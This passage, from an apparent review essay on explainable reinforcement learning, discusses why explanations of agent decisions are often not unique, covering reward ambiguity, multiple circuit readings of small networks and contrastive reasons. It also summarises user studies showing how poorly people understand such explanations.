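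The networks had learned different rules that give the same decisions in the states that come up during five jobs. Gross and colleagues conclude that explanations become underdetermined, with different but equally valid explanations for the same outcomes. That is true if the outcomes of five jobs are the only evidence, but an explanation that fits network 2 may be false of network 3, and a longer shift can reveal the difference. Gross and colleagues also mention that *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) found a similar result in driving, where models with similar accuracy produced clearly different explanations for the same predicted actions.

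### One behaviour, many rewards

People often explain an action by the goal behind it. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer that goal, expressed as a reward function, from an agent's behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, pointed out that a large set of reward functions can make the same policy optimal. For example, a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, since no action is then better than another. They suggested choosing the reward that most clearly separates the observed policy from worse ones. This gives a usable answer, but it doesn't show that the chosen reward is the true one.

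Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much different kinds of behaviour reveal. One source of ambiguity is potential shaping. Take any function $\Phi$ of the state that is zero when the game ends, and change the reward $R_1$ to:

$$R_2(s,a,s') = R_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

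Suppose $R_1$ gives reward only for enemies and divers, and $R_2$ adds $\gamma$ times the next oxygen level minus the current one, with $\gamma$ = 0.99. At 12 units of oxygen, gaining a unit adds 0.99 × 13 − 12 = 0.87 to the reward, and losing one subtracts 1.11, so $R_2$ seems to reward the submarine for air. But over a whole game the extra terms cancel, because each step subtracts what the previous step added, leaving only the starting value, −12. If "up" was worth 31 under $R_1$ and "down" 24, they are worth 19 and 12 under $R_2$, and "up" is still better by 7. We therefore can't tell from behaviour whether the agent surfaces because air itself earns reward or because air lets it keep scoring.

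If an agent always takes the best action, its behaviour shows only which action is best, but if it makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones, its behaviour also shows how much better the best action is. Skalse and colleagues proved that, in a known environment, this second kind of behaviour determines the reward except for two possible changes. One is potential shaping. The other moves reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the action's average reward, and even someone who knew every Q-value couldn't rule it out.

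This remaining ambiguity is harmless until the environment changes. Suppose going up leads to calm water or to a shark with equal probability, and going down always earns 4. Two reward functions assign opposite rewards to the outcomes of going up:

| Reward for calm water / shark | Value of "up" in training | Value of "up" if calm water is 90% likely |
|---|---|---|
| 10 / 0 | 5, so go up | 9, so go up |
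| 0 / 10 | 5, so go up | 1, so go down |

Skalse and colleagues proved a much stronger version of this. Wherever an action has different effects in the new environment, a reward function that fits the behaviour in the old one can give that action any average reward.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed that observing an agent under two discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can resolve the ambiguity when the agent's training also favours some randomness.

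A trained game agent's reward function is recorded, so nobody has to infer it. But the network may still have learned to pursue something else, as the maze agent did when it went for the corner instead of the cheese.

### Forty-five thousand readings of a tiny network

Looking inside the network might seem to settle such doubts. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to search for explanations exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. A person could describe this in at least two ways:

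- at least one input is true, but not both
- the first is true and the second isn't, or the second is true and the first isn't

The descriptions always give the same answer but use different intermediate steps, so it makes sense to ask which one the network follows.

Méloux and colleagues first found 85 circuits, parts of the network that still give every correct answer when the rest is removed. They then assigned each neuron in a circuit a logical operation, such as "and" or "or", that fitted its activations. They could do this in an average of about 536 ways per circuit, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

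One neuron can fit several logical operations because a person has to decide which activations count as "true". Suppose a neuron has two inputs, and its activation is the number of inputs that are true. If activations of 1 and 2 both count as "true", the neuron means "at least one". If only 2 counts, the same neuron means "both".

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that could carry out the steps. A match counted as perfect only if changing those neurons' activations always changed the output as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

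As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit method and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm method. No network had only one circuit interpretation. Networks that learned several logical functions at once had fewer explanations for each, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

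These totals somewhat exaggerate the disagreement, because two circuits may differ by a single connection, and the same algorithm in a different place counts as a separate explanation. A circuit that works alone also resembles a sufficient reason. If a network uses two routes at once to reach its answer, each may pass the test on its own. The 159 matches are harder to dismiss because they passed an intervention test.

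The networks were small and simple, so the result may not hold for large agents. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales needs to show why. Barez and colleagues still list the relation between interpretation and truth among the field's open problems.

### When the question is ambiguous

A decision tree can help separate ambiguity in the question from ambiguity in the representation. Suppose one tree first checks whether oxygen is low, sends the agent up if so, and checks the divers only if not. Another tree checks the divers first. Both trees follow the surfacing rule, so they give the same action in every state.

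For both trees, either the low oxygen or the full load was enough for the submarine to go up. Asking which fact was enough therefore has two correct answers, and no change of design will remove that ambiguity as long as the policy stays the same. But one tree checked oxygen before going up and the other checked the divers, so there is a definite answer about which fact each program checked, and a person who can read the tree can find it. The XOR network is harder to explain, because even people who can see every weight can't say, by the usual standards, which steps it follows.

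Glanois and colleagues blamed the representations that networks learn. The surfacing rule is ambiguous with only two conditions and no network, so this kind of ambiguity doesn't support their claim. The XOR results do support the worry about representations, but they cast doubt on the role of complexity, since few tasks are simpler than XOR.

### Why up and not fire?

One response is to ask a more precise question. "Why did it go up?" doesn't specify what the submarine might have done instead. Suppose that when neither surfacing condition holds, the submarine fires if a shark is close and dives otherwise. A shark was close when the submarine went up.

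| Question | What would have to be different |
|---|---|
| Why up and not fire? | the tank is full and a diver is missing |
| Why up and not down? | the tank is full, a diver is missing and the shark is gone |

Each question now has one answer, and the shark is relevant only to the second. But the contrast doesn't single out oxygen or the divers as the reason, because either condition is enough to make the submarine go up.

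Nor does a contrast always produce a single answer. Darwiche and Ji (2022), in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*, showed how contrastive explanations, the smallest sets of facts whose change could alter the decision, relate to sufficient reasons. Each must include at least one fact from every sufficient reason. If the rule said "and" instead of "or", the number of answers would be reversed:

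| Rule for surfacing | Minimal sufficient reasons | Smallest changes that could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| low oxygen or full load | two: low oxygen; full load | one: change both |
| low oxygen and full load | one: both together | two: refill the tank; remove a diver |

Even the question "What would have changed the decision?" can mean two things. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes facts whose absence would change a decision from missing facts whose presence would change it. It proves that the two kinds of explanation satisfy different formal requirements and so convey different information. A rejected loan applicant might be told that a low income was the reason, or be given a target by being told that an income of $35,000 would have been enough.

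*STACHE* (2025) combines two explanations of an agent's action by reporting the nearby states in which the action stays the same and the smallest changes that alter it. For the submarine, it would report that either refilling the tank or removing a diver alone makes no difference, but doing both changes the action. These two results are enough for a reader to recognise the "or" in the rule.

### What causal tests can rule out

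Another reply is to accept only explanations that pass an intervention test. If a researcher refills the tank and removes a diver but leaves the shark where it is, the submarine no longer surfaces, so the shark was not a sufficient reason. But the submarine does surface with low oxygen alone or a full load of divers alone, so both of those explanations correctly pass the test.

Tests are more useful when the candidate explanations make different predictions in some situations. Extra jobs distinguished the taxi networks, and a new environment can distinguish two reward functions. The explanations of the XOR network had already passed the usual causal test, so Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter standards, under which an explanation must account for all of the network's internal states and justify whatever it leaves out. They doubt that preferring the smallest circuit would help, because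 no single explanation was clearly the simplest in their experiments.

### Reporting every reason

If several explanations are true, an honest answer might include them all. Darwiche and Hirth define the complete reason for a decision as all its sufficient reasons joined by "or". Each decision has only one complete reason, though it can be written in different ways. For the submarine, the complete reason is "oxygen was low or six divers were aboard, and either was enough", which is faithful, determinate and short.

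The complete reason can be short even when there are many minimal sufficient reasons. Suppose a rule has ten parts, each of which requires at least one of two facts, and all 20 facts hold. A minimal sufficient reason takes one fact from each part, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 of them, but the complete reason mentions each of the 20 facts only once. Darwiche and Ji give efficient ways to compute complete reasons for decision trees, but a neural network doesn't have the tree structure that makes this possible.

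Combining explanations of different models is riskier. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) gathers a set of faithful, nearly optimal explanations and gives them to a language model to help it predict, for example, whether a bank's customers will leave. That may improve predictions. But suppose one submarine surfaces only for air, another surfaces only with a full load, and both surface in the same frame. Combining their explanations would suggest that either condition is enough, which is false of both submarines.

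### When ambiguity does no harm

The last reply is that an explanation needs to be useful, not unique. Méloux and colleagues discuss the view that an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict or control the system. Skalse and colleagues make this idea precise for rewards, where ambiguity is harmless if every candidate reward that fits the evidence gives the same result in the intended use.

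By this standard, "oxygen was low" is a good explanation for some purposes and a bad one for others. An engineer can use it to predict that the submarine will still surface if the shark leaves, because a sufficient reason guarantees the action whatever else changes. But the engineer can't use it to predict that a larger tank would keep the submarine down longer, because with six divers aboard the submarine will surface anyway.

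## Do people understand these explanations correctly?

A faithful explanation can still mislead its reader. Someone who reads that the submarine surfaced because oxygen was low might conclude that it would have stayed down with a full tank, which is wrong if six divers were aboard. To find out how often this happens, researchers have to give people explanations and test what they can do with them.

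### What a study has to measure

Many studies ask people what they think of the explanations. *CausalXRL* (2026), which explains agents with small models of causes and effects, asked participants how much they agreed with several statements, presumably on a five-point scale. The average was 4.63 for "the explanations helped me understand", 4.50 for satisfaction, and 4.00 for feeling able to anticipate the agents' next moves. The participants liked the explanations, but these ratings don't measure whether they could predict the moves correctly.

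*Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* recommends tasks with a right answer. For the submarine, they might look like this:

| Task | Question for the participant | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the next action | Will the submarine go up, go down or fire? | People may guess it without the explanation |
| Identify the goal | Did training reward points or survival? | Researchers have to train several agents |
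| Find a change | What would have kept the submarine down? | Finding the smallest change takes much computation |
| Work with the agent | How many divers can you rescue together? | A team can do well without any explanation |

The first drawback is serious in familiar games. Anyone who sees a nearly empty tank will predict that the submarine goes up, so a correct prediction shows that the explanation helped only if people do worse without it. The best task also depends on what the reader wants to know. Bekkemoen (2023), in *Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL)*, distinguishes between questions such as why the agent did something and how to get it to do something else.

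*ReShap*, published in November 2026, uses both kinds of measure. Participants see moments from Atari games and a readable policy, and work out the agent's action by hand. They also watch pairs of clips, one played by the original network and one by its readable replacement, and rate how much they trust each. The first task tests simulatability but not whether participants understand why the agent chose an action, because they can find the right action without knowing what the policy's numbered features stand for.

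### Guessing an agent's goal

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) tested four kinds of explanation on 100 people in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. They trained Ms. Pacman agents with four different rewards: for eating dots, for eating energy pills and the ghosts they make edible, for surviving, and for losing lives as fast as possible. Participants saw a moment from the game and an explanation of one agent's decision, picked which of the four goals the agent had, and said how confident they were. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

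| Explanation | Correct | Correct when confident or very confident | Average rating for understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% | 57% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Sentence describing the next action | 28.7% | 28% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 24% | 3.23 |

People said they were confident or very confident in more than half of their 1,600 answers, but only 38% of those confident answers were right. Their ratings of the explanations were also a poor guide to which ones helped. The sentence about the next action was rated almost the same as the video, although it hardly helped. The reward forecast was rated lowest but came second in accuracy, and that was because of one goal. The forecast showed negative rewards only for the agent whose goal was to lose lives, and people recognised that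 agent about half the time. For the other three goals, they did little better than guessing.

With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for every goal. For the agent that tried to lose lives, 37 of 100 answers were that its goal was to eat dots. Towers and colleagues suggest that a saliency map works only if what is important to the network for a given goal is also what people consider important. A reader who sees a highlighted ghost assumes that the agent is avoiding it, because a sensible player would.

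The test put two of the explanations at a disadvantage, because a saliency map and a sentence about the next action aren't meant to reveal a long-term goal. Several participants also found the instructions confusing. The video did best, but it only shows what the agent does, without giving a cause for any action. Two agents that behave alike for different reasons, like the taxi networks that behaved differently only when they had extra jobs, could produce the same video. Success at this task therefore shows that people can recognise a pattern of behaviour, but it doesn't show that they know what produces it.

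Two earlier studies of agents with different rewards had similar results. Huber and colleagues asked people which sources of reward mattered most to an agent, and Septon and colleagues asked them to choose the better of two agents. According to Towers and colleagues, people did poorly in both studies despite high confidence, and their opinions of the explanations had little or no relation to how accurate their answers were.

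### One policy in four formats

A driving experiment shows that people may prefer the explanation format that helps them less. In *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies*, Tambwekar and Gombolay (2023) had 231 people watch a simulated self-driving car on a three-lane highway. Participants saw four short clips and predicted what the car would do next, choosing from five options. They then repeated the predictions with a description of the car's policy. Each group received the same policy in one of four formats: a decision tree, a program made of if-else statements, a text that followed the tree through a template, or an edited text with simpler wording and indentation.

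The researchers counted correct answers and also calculated a score that takes confidence into account:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{4} c_i^{\text{after}}\,\delta_i^{\text{after}} - \sum_{i=1}^{4} c_i^{\text{before}}\,\delta_i^{\text{before}}$$

Here $\delta_i$ is 1 for a correct answer to question $i$ and −1 for a wrong one, and $c_i$ is the person's confidence, from 0.2 to 1. Greater confidence raises the score when an answer is right and lowers it when the answer is wrong. Someone who goes from a wrong answer with confidence 0.6 to a right one with confidence 0.8 gains 1.4 points. Someone who stays wrong while their confidence rises from 0.4 to 1 loses 0.6 points.

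People with the tree got an estimated 1.1 more of the four questions right than people with the template text, and 1.3 more than people with the edited text. On the score, people with the tree were 2.5 points ahead of people with the edited text, and people with the program were 1.4 points ahead. Yet participants rated the edited text, which helped them least, as significantly more useful than the tree or the program, so the researchers would have recommended it if they had collected only ratings.

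The less experience people had with computer science, the better the edited text did compared with the tree and the program. Only 46 of the 231 participants reported any such experience, and one participant called the program "functionally useless". The experiment compares the formats fairly, but no group repeated the questions without an explanation, so it can't separate the benefit of having an explanation from the benefit of a second try.

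### Reading an explanation while working

People in these experiments had time to read. In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022) studied people who also had a job to do. A person and an agent work together on a house in the game Minecraft. The agent gathers materials and crafts some of the parts, but only the person can build. Two small decision trees control the agent, one to infer what the person is doing and one to choose the agent's action. Each has three questions and four end points, and the researchers wrote both by hand.

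In a first experiment, 48 people watched recorded games with no explanation, with a short phrase stating the agent's current conclusions, or with the full trees with the active path highlighted. The games stopped every two minutes for questions. The explanations made no difference to how well people knew what was happening on the screen, but they helped with harder questions, such as how the agent made its decisions or what it would do next.

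In a second experiment, people played the game themselves while the explanations appeared on the screen. Explanations helped novices, although more detailed ones could overload them. Experts did worse with explanations than without. Paleja and colleagues conclude that paying attention to the explanation hurt experts' performance more than the extra knowledge helped it. These trees were the agent's actual policy and were about as small as a useful policy can be, so experts didn't do worse because the explanations were too long or unfaithful.

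In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), each participant answered questions about a team of agents using explanations from a new method and an older one. With the new method, people both answered more questions correctly and rated the explanations higher, even though these were more complex. The new explanations showed how the agents' tasks depended on each other and which events were uncertain, while the older ones described each agent separately. People apparently accepted the longer explanations because they contained the information needed to answer the questions.

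### Checking a robot against logical rules

Logical rules leave less room for interpretation than a picture does, and many researchers assume that this makes them easy to understand. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested the assumption with signal temporal logic, a language for stating what a robot must do and when. In this language, **F** means "at some time in this period" and **G** means "at every time in this period". A rule for a game of capture the flag might read:

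$$\mathbf{F}_{[0,20]}(\text{at flag}) \;\wedge\; \mathbf{F}_{[20,30]}(\text{at home})$$

The robot must reach the flag within the first 20 steps and be home at some point between steps 20 and 30. A reader can easily imagine a robot that follows this rule and wins, but the rule also allows a route straight through an opponent, which loses the game. To be safe, the rule would also need a condition such as $\mathbf{G}_{[0,30]}(\text{distance to opponent} > 1)$.

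Siu and colleagues showed 62 people a map and a set of such rules, and asked whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win. Participants could answer that the rules guaranteed a win, that they allowed a loss, or that no plan could satisfy them. Each person judged 30 cases, with the rules written as formulas, as English text or as a decision tree. On average they got 45% right, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the rule sets guaranteed a win, so a person who gave that answer every time would have scored about 50%.

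Participants tended to approve the rules, so they were usually right about rules that guaranteed a win and usually wrong about rules that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suspect that people stopped checking once they had thought of one winning plan. This error is especially serious in a safety check, because people miss the dangerous cases.

The format made no significant difference, although participants preferred the English text. Familiarity with formal logic helped a little, but the 13 participants who had it were equally confident whether they were right or wrong, while the others were slightly less confident when wrong. Training doesn't remove the difficulty of other logical languages either. In an earlier study that Siu and colleagues describe, students taking a course on such a language correctly answered 89% of questions about its symbols but only 63% of those about incomplete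 operations.

In *STL*, a follow-up to this experiment, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to make people think harder. Some of the 55 participants had to draw plans that obeyed the rules before they could answer. They needed three winning plans to approve a rule set or one losing plan to reject it. Part of this group also learned immediately if a plan broke the rules.

| Condition | Correct | Average time |
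|---|---|---|
| Judge the rules only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Draw plans first | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Draw plans first, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy are small enough to be due to chance. Overall accuracy was 65%, compared with 45% in the first experiment, but there were only two possible answers this time, so guessing would give 50%. Hurley and colleagues also left out eight people who had given up.

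In the group without feedback, a third of the plans people drew broke the rules. But when a rule set allowed a loss, people who wrongly approved it were more likely to have drawn plans that obeyed it. They understood the rules well enough to follow them but still misjudged them, because three winning plans don't show that every plan the rules allow will win.

People in these experiments had a harder task than following one decision of a rule-based agent. If exactly one rule applies to a state, a reader needs to check only that state, whereas a set of temporal rules allows many possible plans. The results matter when an engineer reads an agent's rules to decide whether it is safe, since that requires thinking about every situation the agent might meet. Computers are better at this than people. For example, Bastani and colleagues' program found the starting position from which their small decision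 tree for Pong would lose, a flaw that ordinary test games had not revealed.

People do better with temporal logic when they use it to ask questions. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), participants without training in logic used a system named ASQ-IT to search for particular behaviour by a driving agent. They could identify suitable queries and interpret the results. Most mistakes came from confusing "the agent is behind another car" with "another car is behind the agent", or from ignoring additional constraints. People reading a predicate like left_of(agent, ladder) could also mix up the two objects, because its meaning depends on their order.

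### Do longer explanations confuse people more?

Automatic measures of readability, such as computing time or the number of checks behind a decision, are all based on the assumption that a smaller explanation is easier to understand. The experiments support this only in part. Siu and colleagues used rule sets of 17 to 49 symbols and found that neither the number of symbols nor the depth of nesting had a significant effect on accuracy, though there was a slight trend towards more errors with more complex rules. Hurley and colleagues used 43 to 97 symbols and found no significant effect either.

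Size may still matter. With about 60 participants and widely varying scores, a moderate effect could go unnoticed, and nobody in these studies had to read a policy with hundreds of rules, like the programs Baugh and colleagues extracted for Blackjack. In Minecraft, even small trees could be too much for novices trying to build a house. Size seems to matter most when people have little time, while the hardest part of checking temporal rules is imagining what they fail to forbid. Ringer and Tokic, who pruned trees to make them more readable, leave the question of which size measures match human understanding to future user studies.

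### How few methods reach a test with people

In his 2026 survey, Saulières lists four needs for the field: comparing methods, agreeing on ways to measure them, running user studies, and building interfaces that make explanations easier to use. Only 23% of the works he counted included a user study. User studies were already rare in an earlier survey by Milani and colleagues, which Towers and colleagues cite. In that survey, 16 of 74 papers (22%) included one.

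The share is even lower across research on explaining AI systems of any kind. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 such papers, of which only 128, or 0.7%, included a study with people. Siu and colleagues examined 25 papers that claimed people could interpret temporal logic, and none had tested the claim on anyone but the paper's own authors.

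Counting user studies also overstates how much researchers know about whether people understand explanations, because some of those studies collected only ratings. Saulières mentions Doshi-Velez and Kim's division of evaluations into tests with experts on the real task, tests with ordinary people on a simpler task, and formulas that need no people. The experiments with Ms. Pacman, the highway and capture the flag belong to the second group. None of them shows what an engineer could do with an explanation after months of working with the same agent.

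Evidence from complex environments is scarcer still. The highway has three lanes of traffic moving in the same direction, and the opponents in both capture-the-flag experiments never move. Minecraft is a much richer world, but its agent followed trees that people had written. Ms. Pacman comes closest to what Glanois and colleagues had in mind, because the network learned from images and the screen contained many objects. With three of the four explanations tested there, people scored at or not far above chance.

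None of these four settings included an agent from the three families that Glanois and colleagues judged insufficient. Pham and Cangelosi evaluated their attention maps by eye. Emunds and colleagues counted the checks in NEXUS's rules but did not ask anyone to use the rules, so nobody knows whether a person who reads the four rules for Seaquest can predict when the submarine will stop fetching divers and start fighting.
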